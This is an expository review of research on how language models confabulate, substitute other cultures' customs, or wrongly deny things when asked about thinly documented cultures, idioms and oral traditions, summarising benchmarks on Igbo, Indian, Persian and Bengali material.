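Suppose a researcher asks a model about two harvest customs, a real one that nobody has written down and one she made up. The model has no evidence about either, so the answer "I don't know of it" is true for both. The answer "There is no such custom" is false for the real one and correct for the invented one only by luck.

Denial is sometimes justified, because a thing's absence from the corpus can be evidence that it does not exist. How strong the evidence is depends on how thoroughly the corpus covers the subject. As an illustration, assume that half of the names people ask about are real, and that 99% of real French cheeses appear in the corpus. A cheese that doesn't appear then has a probability of being real of

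(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 1%

If only 5% of a region's real crafts appear, the probability for an absent craft is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49%

A model can fairly safely deny the cheese, but denying the craft is hardly better than tossing a coin.

*Meta-Cultural Competence* (Saha, Pandey and Choudhury, 2025) describes a similar dilemma in a thought experiment. An octopus taps the telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages of two pairs of friends. A shipwreck then strands a third pair, one on each island, and one of them asks whether the other is there. The octopus can say no, which would shut out people whose culture it hasn't learned. More likely, it will reply in the style of the friends it already knows, which will soon sound wrong. Saha and colleagues argue that the octopus should notice the unfamiliar pattern and go back to listening.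 A language model doesn't have to keep up an impersonation, so it can also say that it doesn't know.

Substitution is harder to judge between neighbouring peoples. In *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026), a study of how models adapt maths problems to other cultures, the instructions specified pupils in India who learn in Bengali. Of the 101 adapted problems that mentioned a currency, 77 used the taka, the currency of Bangladesh, which is plainly a substitution. Another case is less clear. One adaptation replaced a Western song with "Amar Sonar Bangla", the national anthem of Bangladesh, but its writer, Rabindranath Tagore, came from Calcutta, and pupils there may know it well. If a custom belongs to both peoples, the answer is correct wherever the model got it, and often only someone local can say whether it does. Translators also replace one culture's items with another's on purpose.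 *From Words to Worlds* (2026), a benchmark for translating culture-specific expressions, counts this as a "mis-substitution" only when the replacement is misleading or not equivalent.

A model can also hedge about one detail and invent another. It might write that it isn't sure what people in Jugihati call the towel, but that weavers there have sold it since the 1850s. The date is a confabulation, but Kim and colleagues would count the whole reply as expressed uncertainty. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) checked 64 abstentions by hand and found false information in 11 of them.

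Labelling each statement separately makes it possible to tell these errors apart. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of errors in Arabic answers, gives a wrong name and a made-up source different labels even when they appear in the same reply. Contradictions of known facts made up 58.9% of the false passages and invented content 11.1%, but invented content rose to 28.7% in geography, a difference that a single accuracy score would not show.

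*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) had models rate 150 everyday situations for each of 90 named societies, and then again with no society named. When no society was named, each model's ratings resembled those it gave for the United States. If someone asks what a bride wears without naming a culture, "a white dress" is incomplete rather than wrong, and a better answer would ask where the wedding is. The same answer is a substitution if the user has named a people whose brides wear something else.

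### What multiple choice hides

The Igbo, a people of about 30 million in southern Nigeria, have passed on much of their knowledge by word of mouth. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) used community sources to write 296 questions about topics such as food, kinship and funerals. One question is how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five pieces. Each question has English and Igbo versions, in both multiple-choice and open form. The model answers the open questions in two to four sentences.

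The wrong options help to identify substitution. Of the 888, 292 apply Western assumptions, 174 give a Yoruba or Hausa custom in place of the Igbo one, and 166 use a stereotype about Africa as a whole. The other 256 are shallow descriptions. Unlike a plain accuracy score, a model's wrong choice therefore gives some evidence of how it went wrong.

With English questions, seven of the eight models chose the right option more than 96% of the time. The eighth often reached its output limit before answering. The models did far worse when they had to explain the answer themselves. On the 59 questions that a native-speaking linguist marked, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time, but only 2.3% of its explanations were fully correct. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose the right option 97.2% of the time, and 26.0% of its explanations were fully correct. No other model got more than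 4.5% of its explanations fully right.

Blind guessing explains little of this gap. If GPT-4o mini knew a share *k* of the answers and guessed at random among four options on the rest, then

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.87

which makes *k* about 83%. It is more likely that the wrong options were easy to rule out. One proverb says that people share resources first among the extended family and then within the household. A wrong option has them dividing everything into equal individual portions for the sake of egalitarianism, which someone who knew nothing about the Igbo could probably reject. Strict marking may have widened the gap too. A single linguist marked every answer, under instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt.

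Neither format can show admitted ignorance. In the multiple-choice format, models had to select exactly one option, and none of the options was "I don't know". The open questions asked for an explanation without extra commentary, and none of the linguist's thirteen labels for answers covered an admission of ignorance. Blank and fabricated answers both got zero for accuracy. We can't tell from these results whether the models would have admitted ignorance if the instructions had allowed it.

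The benchmark separates knowledge from fluency. GPT-4o mini scored 2.0 out of 2 for language but averaged 0.06 out of 2 for accuracy. Even when both the question and the answer were in English, the linguist classified 93% of explanations mainly as hallucination and only 4% as correct. Asking the question in Igbo made no statistically significant difference to accuracy for six of the eight models, so language was not the main obstacle. Gemini 2.0 Flash was actually more accurate in Igbo, scoring 0.78 with everything in Igbo and 0.24 with everything in English. Most of the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

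An LLM judge would have missed much of this. Uzor and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash mark the other seven models' explanations. Its agreement with the linguist was 0.83 on language but only 0.11 on accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Its average accuracy score was 0.57, while the linguist's was 0.05. Because there was only one human marker, part of that difference may come from the linguist's strictness.

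### Local names and borrowed content

Local names can also make a model seem to know more about a culture than it does. *Beyond Surface Cues* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89,253 outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese. The models completed sentences and wrote stories and news reports about 18 occupations. Software extracted 4,562 cultural markers, such as Grandma Li, croissants and the Tooth Fairy, from the stories and reports. An LLM then rated each marker from 1 to 7 for its relevance to the context associated with each language. On average, markers scored 2.4 to 4.8 points higher for the context of the language they came from. On its own, this result would look like good evidence of cultural grounding.

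Feng and colleagues then trained a classifier to identify the source language from a single marker. It was right 99.1% of the time with the original wording, where the script alone distinguishes Chinese from French. Accuracy fell to 72.1% when they translated the markers into English, and to 55.8% when they also replaced names with a neutral token. Chance was 33.3%, so about two thirds of the classifier's advantage over chance depended on wording and names. The remaining third suggests that some of the content, such as dishes and festivals, also differed.

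The study covers only three well-documented languages, and fewer than 7% of the stories and reports contained any marker. Removing names can also remove real cultural content, such as the name of a temple. Still, the method could be adapted to test for substitution. A model could describe an American wedding but give the bride and groom Igbo names, and a checker who only counted Igbo names would approve the story. Researchers could translate such stories, mask the names and ask Igbo readers whether they still recognize the wedding as Igbo.

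### Invented names and the option to abstain

Researchers often make up names to study what models do without information. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they do this because nobody can establish whether an obscure real name was in a model's training corpus. It generates new names from the letter patterns of real ones, then removes any that turn up in databases or web searches. Such names are good for detecting confabulation, because any detail a model gives about them must be invented. They can't measure false denial, because none of them refers to anything real, and a model that called everything unfamiliar non-existent would get a perfect score.

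Measuring false denial takes real things that the corpus barely covers, preferably alongside similar invented ones. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) has a suitable design, although its purpose is to study the side effects of training models on false documents. It pairs each fictional entity with a real one of the same type and asks whether each is real or fictional. From the model's probabilities for the next word, it calculates

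*p* = *P*(real) / (*P*(real) + *P*(fictional))

The average *p* for the real entities was about 0.95, so the models evidently recognised most of them. If researchers used thinly documented customs instead, a low average for the real ones would indicate false denial. A model with no information should give real and invented customs about the same *p*, so the lack of a difference would not be a fault. But the question allows only "real" or "fictional", and a model with no information needs another possible answer.

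Adding an "Unknown" option can change a model's answers to questions it is able to solve. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models 1,000 logic problems whose answer was either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", had nearly the same effect. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. On exam questions with four options, adding "Unknown" made little difference.

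When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain and retested the models on the problems they had abstained on, about 66% of the answers were right. They conclude that the models had abstained because of a bias, not because they couldn't answer. This is only partly convincing, because guessing between true and false gives 50%. If the models could solve a share *k* of these problems and guessed on the rest, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.66, so *k* is about 32%. On that assumption, roughly a third of the abstentions were false and the rest may have reflected real uncertainty. The models also abstained more on harder problems, as they should. The effect was weaker in larger models, and nobody has shown that it extends from logic problems to questions about customs.

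Other tests show too little abstention. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a set of questions with several correct options, used either "none of the above" or "I don't know" as the signal for a model to stop choosing. With "I don't know", three small models tended to choose too many options, though the differences were slight.

Kim and colleagues tested an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Adding it to their set of test conditions cut confabulations from 36% to 4% of errors and raised expressed uncertainty from 2% to 32%. These figures may overstate the instruction's effect, because a question counted as uncertain if the model never got it right and expressed doubt under even one condition. The model may still have confabulated under most of the others. The labels also cover only questions that the model first got wrong, so they don't measure how many correct answers would be lost by adding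 the instruction.

A careful tester would ask each question both with and without the option to abstain. If a model abstains when allowed to but answers correctly when it must answer, and does so across several rephrasings, its abstention was probably false.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Few studies report confabulation, substitution and admitted ignorance separately. Kim and colleagues found that only 35% of 91 papers on hallucination defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but four said their own work had done so.

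This example, with made-up numbers, shows what a single score can hide. Two models each answer 100 questions about one region's crafts and customs.

| Response | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 50 | 50 |
| Confabulation | 8 | 20 |
| Substitution | 32 | 4 |
| Admission of ignorance | 6 | 12 |
| False abstention | 2 | 12 |
| Generic answer | 1 | 1 |
| False denial | 1 | 1 |

Both models have an accuracy of 50%. A has a confabulation rate of 8% and a substitution rate of 32%, while B has rates of 20% and 4%. False abstentions make up 2% of A's responses and 12% of B's, but they are more informative as a share of the questions that each model could have answered. If we assume that neither model had the information wherever it gave a wrong or generic answer, A could have answered 52% of the questions and wrongly abstained on 4% of those. B could have answered 62% and wrongly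 abstained on 19% of those. B therefore had the information to answer more questions than A, although their accuracy is the same.

B is safer for a nurse who has just moved to the region and can't check the answers. Excluding abstentions and generic answers, 25 of B's 75 replies (33%) are false, compared with 41 of A's 91 (45%).

An editor compiling a handbook of the region's crafts might be better off with A. If she knows the region well, she can strike out most of A's 32 substitutions on sight, because they describe other people's customs. She then has eight confabulations to catch, compared with twenty from B. Confabulations are harder to spot, since an invented name for a towel can sound plausible if she has never visited the village it supposedly comes from. A's advantage shrinks if its substitutions come from neighboring peoples, whose customs are easier to mistake for the region's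 own.

A may do more harm over time to the people whose customs these are. Its substitutions all come from better-documented cultures, so many users could read and repeat the same wrong account.

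## Confabulation about things the corpus barely mentions

Asking a model about made-up names is the most direct way to measure confabulation. Jung and Gonen's test, PhantomBench, uses 62,411 names of non-existent diseases, scientific concepts, festivals, elections and the like.

### Made-up names

A program assembled the names from pieces of real ones. To make the 36,901 technical terms, it split words and joined the pieces. For example, it combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" with it to make "entermolecule chemistry". To make the 25,510 names of events, creative works and places, it added a rarer word to a common pattern, as in "Battle for Wagner".

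This produced 109,573 candidates. Jung and Gonen searched for each one, in four styles of capitalisation, in Dolma, a public and mostly English corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens. They threw out the 28% that appeared at least once, then thinned out patterns that occurred too often.

The researchers asked four basic questions about each name: whether the thing exists, what it means, when it began or took place, and where. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each reply as an abstention or not, counting expressions of doubt, corrections to the question and requests for context as abstentions. The hallucination rate is the share of replies that were not abstentions.

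Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about the whole set. On average, they treated a made-up name as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, about 22% for "when" questions, about 29% for "where" questions, and 33.4% when asked what it meant. Asking what something means implies that it exists, and the models were more likely to accept that implication than to say themselves that the thing existed. People who ask about a custom seldom start by asking whether it exists, so the higher figures are closer to ordinary use.

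Over the four questions, the rate was 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, 9.1% for Qwen 2.5, 33.9% for Mistral and 73.3% for Gemma 3. Without Gemma 3, the averages would be considerably lower, at about 10% for existence and 23% for meaning.

The date questions are better evidence of confabulation, because some of the answers about meaning are arguably fair readings of the name. Anyone could infer from the name of the invented "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" that it shows short films in Melbourne, but not when it started. Gemma 3 answered 77% of the date questions.

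### Newer, larger and specialised models

Jung and Gonen tested 17 more models on smaller samples. The table gives hallucination rates on 1,060 made-up terms for some of these models and for two of the original six.

| Model | Does it exist? (%) | What does it mean? (%) | When? (%) | Where? (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 26 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 51 | 6 | 22 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
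| Qwen 3 32B | 4 | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33 | 87 | 69 | 85 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 4 | 55 | 55 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 33 | 12 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7 | 37 | 7 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6 | 42 | 14 | 27 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in the study, did worse than 3.5 Flash on every question except whether a term exists, where the two were nearly equal. For made-up events, works and places, 3.6 Flash did worse on all four questions. The only commercial models in the study were Google's, so its results don't cover the latest ones from Anthropic or OpenAI.

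Qwen 3 mostly improved as it grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion version was worse than the 14-billion one. When asked where a made-up event, work or place was, the larger model answered 43% of the time, compared with 16% for the smaller one.

GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers, almost never affirmed that made-up terms existed, yet it gave a place of origin for more than 70% of them. Its rates were lower with a medium amount of reasoning, but it often ran out of space before finishing. It completed only a quarter of its answers to the "where" questions on terms, and the published rates exclude the rest, so the improvement may partly reflect which questions it finished.

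Specialist training had mixed effects. SaulLM, a version of Mistral trained on legal text, described made-up legal terms 90% of the time, compared with 64% for Mistral itself. BioMistral, a biomedical version, was also worse than the original on made-up medical terms. MedGemma, Google's medical model, had a rate of 47%, which is high for a medical model but well below the 90% of the general Gemma model of the same size.

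A model can have a low confabulation rate because it declines questions often, without recognizing which ones it can't answer. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) gave 13 older models questions whose answers were in Wikipedia, and so presumably in their training data. Llama 3.1 8B, which did best of the original six in Jung and Gonen's test, declined 83% of these questions and answered fewer than 9% correctly. GPT-4o declined 4% and got 53% right. Jung and Gonen also noticed that their most cautious models abstained more often on common, real things.

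Bang and colleagues also tested models on made-up names. Every model accepted made-up species and medicines as real more often than made-up businesses, events and products. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the first group and 19% of the second. A Latin species name may seem real even to someone who has never heard of it, and a craft name in an unfamiliar language could have the same effect, though they did not test that. They set the made-up businesses and events in places that books mention often, sometimes or rarely, which might have shown whether models invent more about little-documented places. But the paper reports the lowest rate for the middle group and, a few sentences later, explains why that group had the highest.

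Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions closely and found false information in 11 of them. Asked about a made-up "Delta Air train crash", Mistral correctly replied that it was not a widely known incident, but then gave a false account of a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport on 1 November 2017. The sample is small, so the true share of abstentions containing errors could be anywhere from about 10% to 28%. The benchmark counts every abstention as a success, so its rates understate how much the models invent.

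### From made-up names to rare things

Answers about rare, real things are hard to grade because someone has to establish the truth about each one. Made-up names would be a convenient substitute if models responded to them the same way they respond to rare, real ones.

To find out, Jung and Gonen took real names from the same sources. They called a name rare if it had at most 15 matches in Dolma and common if it had at least 500. They then calculated how often each of eight models abstained on each of the four questions, separately for terms and for other names. Across these 64 combinations, abstention rates for made-up names correlated at 0.777 with those for rare names, but only at 0.306 with those for common names. Models also abstained in similar ways on made-up and rare names, whereas with common names they more often accepted that the thing existed and declined only to give the detail.

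A model that readily describes made-up things will therefore probably answer readily about rare ones too. The comparison measures only how often models abstain, so it doesn't show whether those answers are false. A model may well know something about a disease with a dozen mentions. Part of the correlation must also come from general caution, since a model that abstains a lot will do so on both made-up and rare names.

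Extending the findings from rare diseases to small cultures is a bigger step, because even the rare names in the study had already been catalogued in a medical vocabulary, a glossary or a public database. Festivals are perhaps the closest category to customs, though a film festival in Melbourne is not much like a harvest rite. The six original models did worse on festivals than their average, describing 42% of the made-up ones and giving a location for 40%.

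The corpus search is also less reliable for customs and crafts than for diseases and elections. When Jung and Gonen checked 2,260 of their names with a web search, it flagged only 4.6% as real, and leaving those out barely changed the results. But if someone built the same test from Bengali craft names, a search of Dolma might well find nothing for Buti gamcha, the towel from Jugihati, and the scoring would then count a correct description as a confabulation.

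### Stories set in India

People need to know a place to spot what a model gets wrong about it. In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recruited 108 people from 71 cities, towns and villages in India to mark errors in stories set where they came from. Six models wrote the 540 stories, each meant to be about 1,000 words long, in English and 13 Indian languages. The prompts included a visit to a local market and a tourist's stay with a family.

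The annotators looked for seven categories of error: cultural inaccuracies, unlikely scenarios, clichés, oversimplifications, factual errors, language errors and lapses of logic. The researchers had drawn up these categories from discussions and surveys with 24 other people. The annotators found at least one error in 88% of the stories and an average of 5.42 per story, or about one error for every five sentences.

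Only some of these are confabulations. In the earlier discussions and surveys, participants read stories by GPT-4, one of which sent its hero to the "Guntur Uppala Kambam", a market in Guntur that does not exist. Another called the decorative art at a Kolkata wedding "rangoli", a word used across India, when the local word is "alpana". That is closer to a generic answer than to a confabulation, and a misspelled college name is neither. Fiction also allows some invention, and only one person annotated each of the 540 stories. The 88% is therefore best read as the share of stories in which a local reader would correct something.

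Stories in languages with a moderate amount of text, such as Hindi and Bengali, had 56% more errors than English stories, and stories in languages with less text, such as Odia and Gujarati, had four times as many. Most of the additional errors were in grammar, spelling and word choice. But cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.7 in the first group and 0.4 in the second, apparently because these stories mentioned fewer dishes, clothes, rituals and other culturally specific things.

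Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people had about one more error than stories set in cities of a million or more, and cultural and factual errors increased the most. People write less about small towns, so this fits the link between how often training data mentions something and how accurately a model describes it. But Bhagat and colleagues did not count mentions, so they can only suggest fewer mentions as the reason.

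The study describes a trade-off between inaccurate and generic stories. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B made the fewest errors, 3.5 per story, but it also mentioned the fewest culturally specific things, about 46. Aya 32B, a model designed to be multilingual and multicultural, mentioned 70 and made 7.8 errors. Participants were unhappy with both kinds of story. The trade-off isn't fixed, though, since Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned 87 such things and made only 3.9 errors. It misrepresented 4.5% of them, compared with 8.6% for Llama and 11.4% for Aya. Llama evidently made few errors in large part because it mentioned so few culturally specific things.

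Missing knowledge cannot explain all these errors. Bhagat and colleagues turned the errors into 1,683 direct questions, and the same models correctly answered 77% of the English ones and 60% of those in Indian languages. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, because 43% of the English questions were multiple choice or true-or-false. Still, many of the mistakes in the stories seem to concern things the models could get right when asked directly.

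### Fake Persian idioms

Idioms are a good test of confabulation because their wording is fixed, so a plausible alternative is wrong. Persian speakers say "The moon won't stay behind the clouds", but they have no such saying about the sun. The sun version is one of 200 fake idioms that Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) showed to six models in *FFE-HALLU*. Some fakes changed a word in a real idiom or reversed its meaning. Others imitated the form of a proverb or mentioned rituals and historical figures. Native speakers confirmed that none of the fakes occurred in dictionaries or ordinary use.

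On average, GPT-4.1 accepted 14.5% of the fakes as real, Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 62% and Gemma 3 27B accepted 83%. But the answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. The researchers asked about each expression twice, once whether it was real and once whether it was fake, and DeepSeek-V3 accepted 3.5% of the fakes under one wording and 63% under the other. A model that tends to answer "no" would accept few fakes when asked "Is it real?" and many when asked "Is it fake?", while a model that tends to answer "yes" would do the reverse. The effect is clearly large, but its direction is unclear because the paper's main text and appendix disagree about which wording produced which rate.

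This part of the test contained no real idioms, so it could not detect false denial. In another part, Hosseini and colleagues gave the models a meaning and asked for a matching idiom. GPT-4.1 gave a correct idiom 60.5% of the time, a real idiom with the wrong meaning 19% of the time, and something that isn't a Persian idiom 20.5% of the time. When asked for an idiom about someone who feels superior to others, one model offered "a mouse in a haystack". The real idiom compares such a person to a special thread spun separately.

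Qwen3-235B rejected most of the fake Persian idioms but rarely produced the right real one. Given an idiom's meaning, it supplied the correct idiom 7% of the time, and 69.5% of its answers were not idioms. When it had to find a Persian equivalent for an English idiom, 94% of its answers were not idioms. These non-idioms include inventions, but also literal phrases and word-for-word translations, which a Persian speaker would probably notice. The instructions told the models to supply an expression and didn't mention that they could say they didn't know one.

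Persian idioms are well documented, and the researchers took the real ones from online dictionaries. A language whose sayings nobody has collected would be harder for a model to handle and for researchers to test. Even in Persian, GPT-4.1 did poorly when the researchers had it grade the other models. It frequently classified invented idioms as real ones with the wrong meaning, although it could search the web.

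### Oral traditions and languages with less text

Evidence on oral traditions is thinner. The strongest comes from the Igbo study by Uzor and colleagues, in which a linguist judged most of the models' explanations to be hallucination. Rathore (2026), in *Which India Survives Translation?*, had Claude Sonnet and Gemini write 54 short pieces in the style of a sung epic from Rajasthan, classical Tamil poetry and Bengali folk tales. Software then measured how closely the pieces resembled English translations of the originals. The pieces were closer to their own tradition than to the other two, but the similarity dropped sharply when the request was in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali. The drop may be an artefact, because the software was comparing English reference texts with pieces that were presumably in another language. Similarity scores also can't show whether a model invented an episode.

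Questions with a false premise show more clearly what changes with language. An example is "Who is the Prime Minister of Gujarat?", since Indian states have chief ministers. *BHRAM-IL* (Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models on such questions in English, Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi and Odia. The models detected the false premise 57% of the time in English but only about 38% of the time in the Indian languages. In Odia, the figure fell from 37% to 27% when the instructions were also in Odia. Because the premises were equally false in every language, the lower rates reflect a weaker ability to detect them.

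Models also confabulate when they are given text containing the answer. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) supplied Wikipedia passages with their questions and used a trained classifier to detect unsupported content in the answers. Across five models, it flagged 1% to 7% of English answers and 18% to 60% of Icelandic ones. These errors come from weak reading or writing of Icelandic rather than missing facts, though Thoresen and Smart acknowledge that the classifier may also raise more false alarms in smaller languages. A smaller study of conversations, *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages* (2025), found less hallucination in Mandarin than in Hindi or Farsi. It classes all three as low-resource, a questionable label for Mandarin.

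The main evidence against a link between scarce training data and hallucination comes from *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025). The study collected long answers from 11 open models in 30 languages and found no correlation between a language's hallucination rate and its share of Common Crawl or its number of Wikipedia articles. Rates ranged from 5.8% of tokens for Sindhi, whose Wikipedia has only 18,000 articles, to 16.8% for Hebrew.

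They could not check all these answers by hand, so they trained a detector to find false passages and corrected for its mistakes:

rate = (*P* × *H*) / (*R* × *N*) × 100%

Here *H* is the number of tokens the detector flagged, *N* is the total number of tokens, *P* is the share of flagged tokens that are false, and *R* is the share of false tokens that the detector flags. If the detector flags 100 of 1,000 tokens, 80% of those are false, and it catches half of all false tokens, the estimated rate is (0.8 × 100) / (0.5 × 1,000), or 16%.

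The correction depends on the accuracy of the estimates of *P* and *R*. For 25 of the 30 languages, including Sindhi and Hebrew, these estimates came from answers with errors inserted by GPT-4. In five well-resourced languages, rates based on these inserted errors agreed fairly well with rates based on human marking, with a correlation of 0.83. It is unknown whether they would agree for Sindhi. All the models were small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

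A rate per token also doesn't reflect how much the model wrote. Answers were longer in languages that were better represented in the training data, and so contained more false tokens in total. Ul Islam and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the relevant information an answer covered. A short, generic answer in Sindhi could therefore have a very low rate of false tokens, much as the Indian-language stories contained fewer cultural inaccuracies because they had less cultural content.

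The choice of questions does the most to reconcile this result with the findings on frequency. GPT-4 wrote the questions from articles in each language's own Wikipedia that were at least 2,000 characters long and showed signs of editing by several people. Every question was therefore about something that speakers of the language had already documented fairly well, and that English pages perhaps cover too. Kandpal and colleagues compared rare and common facts within English, whereas Ul Islam and colleagues compared large and small languages and left out subjects without a substantial article. A model could be about as accurate on documented subjects in Sindhi as in English and still make things up about a Sindhi custom that nobody has described.

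Researchers could separate the two effects by asking models about well-documented and barely documented subjects in both a large and a small language, then checking the answers with local people. If the number of mentions matters most, models should do badly on the barely documented subjects in both languages.

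## Substitution from better-documented cultures

Someone in Egypt asked an AI system in English for the average cost of a wedding, and the estimates bore no relation to Egyptian prices. Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026) collected this complaint and others from 81 volunteers. The question didn't mention Egypt, so the system had to pick a country or ask for one. The answer was useless to this person but not false. It would have been wrong if the question had named Egypt and the system had still given American prices.

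A model's default is the culture it assumes when a question doesn't name one. Using the default is an error only if something else, such as an earlier message, has made the intended culture clear. A replacement is an answer that belongs to a different culture from the one the question names, and it is always an error. Research on "cultural bias" often treats defaults and replacements as the same thing, but a model could have a strong default and still answer correctly whenever the user names a culture.

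### Questions that name no culture

Earlier research mostly described the default as Western. A well-known example is *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan, Ritter and Xu, 2024), which introduced the CAMeL test. According to Hasan and colleagues, the paper found a Western bias even in models trained only on Arabic, and traced part of it to the content of Arabic Wikipedia. A corpus in a people's own language can evidently contain a lot about other peoples.

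The word "Western" describes more recent results less well. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 questions such as "What traditional dances exist?", asked each one in 24 languages, and told eight models to choose the place themselves. Another model extracted the countries from the answers, with 98% accuracy on a sample of 264.

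The models chose a country where the language of the question is official about two thirds of the time. The share ranged from 43% for Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. Among other countries, Japan was the most common choice for five models and the United States for two, and the two tied for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Japan appeared in only about 5% of answers across all languages. But it appeared in 27% of answers in English, nearly as often as all the countries with English as an official language combined (31%), and in fewer than 1% in Bengali.

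The smaller the language, the more often the models' answers were about a country where it is spoken. Answers to questions in Assamese were about India 83% of the time, and the number of different countries that came up in a language's answers closely followed its share of Common Crawl (a rank correlation of 0.84). The Assamese figure doesn't show that the answers reflected Assamese culture, because India has 1.4 billion people and a wedding custom from Delhi would also count as Indian.

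*Common to Whom?* (2026) found that models also favor certain regions within India. When no region was named, they chose practices from Central India 1.25 to 1.46 times as often as expected and from North India 1.14 to 1.32 times as often. They mostly neglected the west and the east. The paper attributes this to Hindi, which dominates Indian-language web content, and to Hindi media and Bollywood, which shape how India appears at home and abroad. Language is probably the larger factor, since Bollywood's studios are in Mumbai, in the west.

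A default can also affect answers to questions that aren't about culture. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) translated models' answers into English and had an LLM judge assign each one to a culture, such as Indian, Chinese or Latin American. The judge still assigned most answers to a culture that matched the language of the original question.

The preference for Japan seems to come from post-training. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared open models before and after post-training, in English only, and measured how evenly each spread its choices over countries. They used normalised entropy, which is 1 for a perfectly even spread and 0 if every answer names the same country. It fell in eleven of twelve comparisons. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it fell from 0.84 after pretraining to 0.63 after supervised fine-tuning on sample answers, and further training left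 it at 0.64. Over the same period, the number of countries the model mentioned rose from 102 to 158, but it named a few of them much more often than before.

We would expect this if fine-tuning examples supply the fallback answer, as in the blind-guess experiments with the letters B and C. Perhaps the people or models that write such examples choose Japan when an example calls for a culture with recognisable traditions. Nobody has checked the fine-tuning data for this, although OLMo's is public.

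The default also depends on what the question is about. Japan drops to third or fourth place among foreign countries for politics and history, and the United States leads for geography and the economy. For everyday norms, as mentioned earlier, models lean towards the United States. A model may thus take its examples of tradition from one country and its idea of normal conduct from another. (Values and moral judgement raise further problems, which a later section takes up.)

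### Bengali questions in English and Bangla

Hasan and colleagues ran the most extensive test of what happens when a question does name a culture. Their dataset, CulturalNB, contains 717 questions on Bengali history, literature, religion, geography and traditional medicine, including the one about the Jugihati towel. Three bilingual annotators translated and labelled the questions without AI tools, classing 444 as local knowledge, 48 as contested and 225 as known well beyond Bangladesh.

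Nine models answered each question in Bangla and in English, once from memory and once with a passage containing the answer. Their instructions were to answer only from the cultural context of a Bengali community, so an answer from another culture is a substitution, not a default the model used because no culture was specified.

Two LLM judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Mistral 4 Small, then marked the answers. The main measure is the "global substitution rate", and the rates reported here are from the GPT judge.

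| Model | Bangla, from memory | Bangla, with passage | English, from memory | English, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.213 | 0.260 | 0.430 | 0.605 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.286 | 0.338 | 0.668 | 0.745 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.319 | 0.281 | 0.613 | 0.721 |
| Mistral Large | 0.319 | 0.333 | 0.675 | 0.800 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.320 | 0.349 | 0.717 | 0.757 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.322 | 0.275 | 0.616 | 0.788 |
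| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.334 | 0.333 | 0.713 | 0.766 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.344 | 0.349 | 0.773 | 0.807 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.398 | 0.348 | 0.706 | 0.750 |

Every model has a much higher rate in English. More surprisingly, every English rate goes up when the model is given a passage containing the answer. Hasan and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because if it were, the passage would have removed most of the problem. They think a question in English draws models towards globally dominant accounts even when the local one is available.

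The Mistral judge's rates for answers from memory were far higher, from 0.522 to 0.794 in Bangla and from 0.686 to 0.864 in English. Its ratings agreed that English was worse for all nine models, with and without the passage. They agreed on the effect of the passage in English for only seven models.

### What the substitution rate measures

The rate is easy to misread as the share of answers that contain a substitution. Its definition is in the paper's appendix:

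rate = Σ (1 − *A*) × *K* × *D* / Σ *K*

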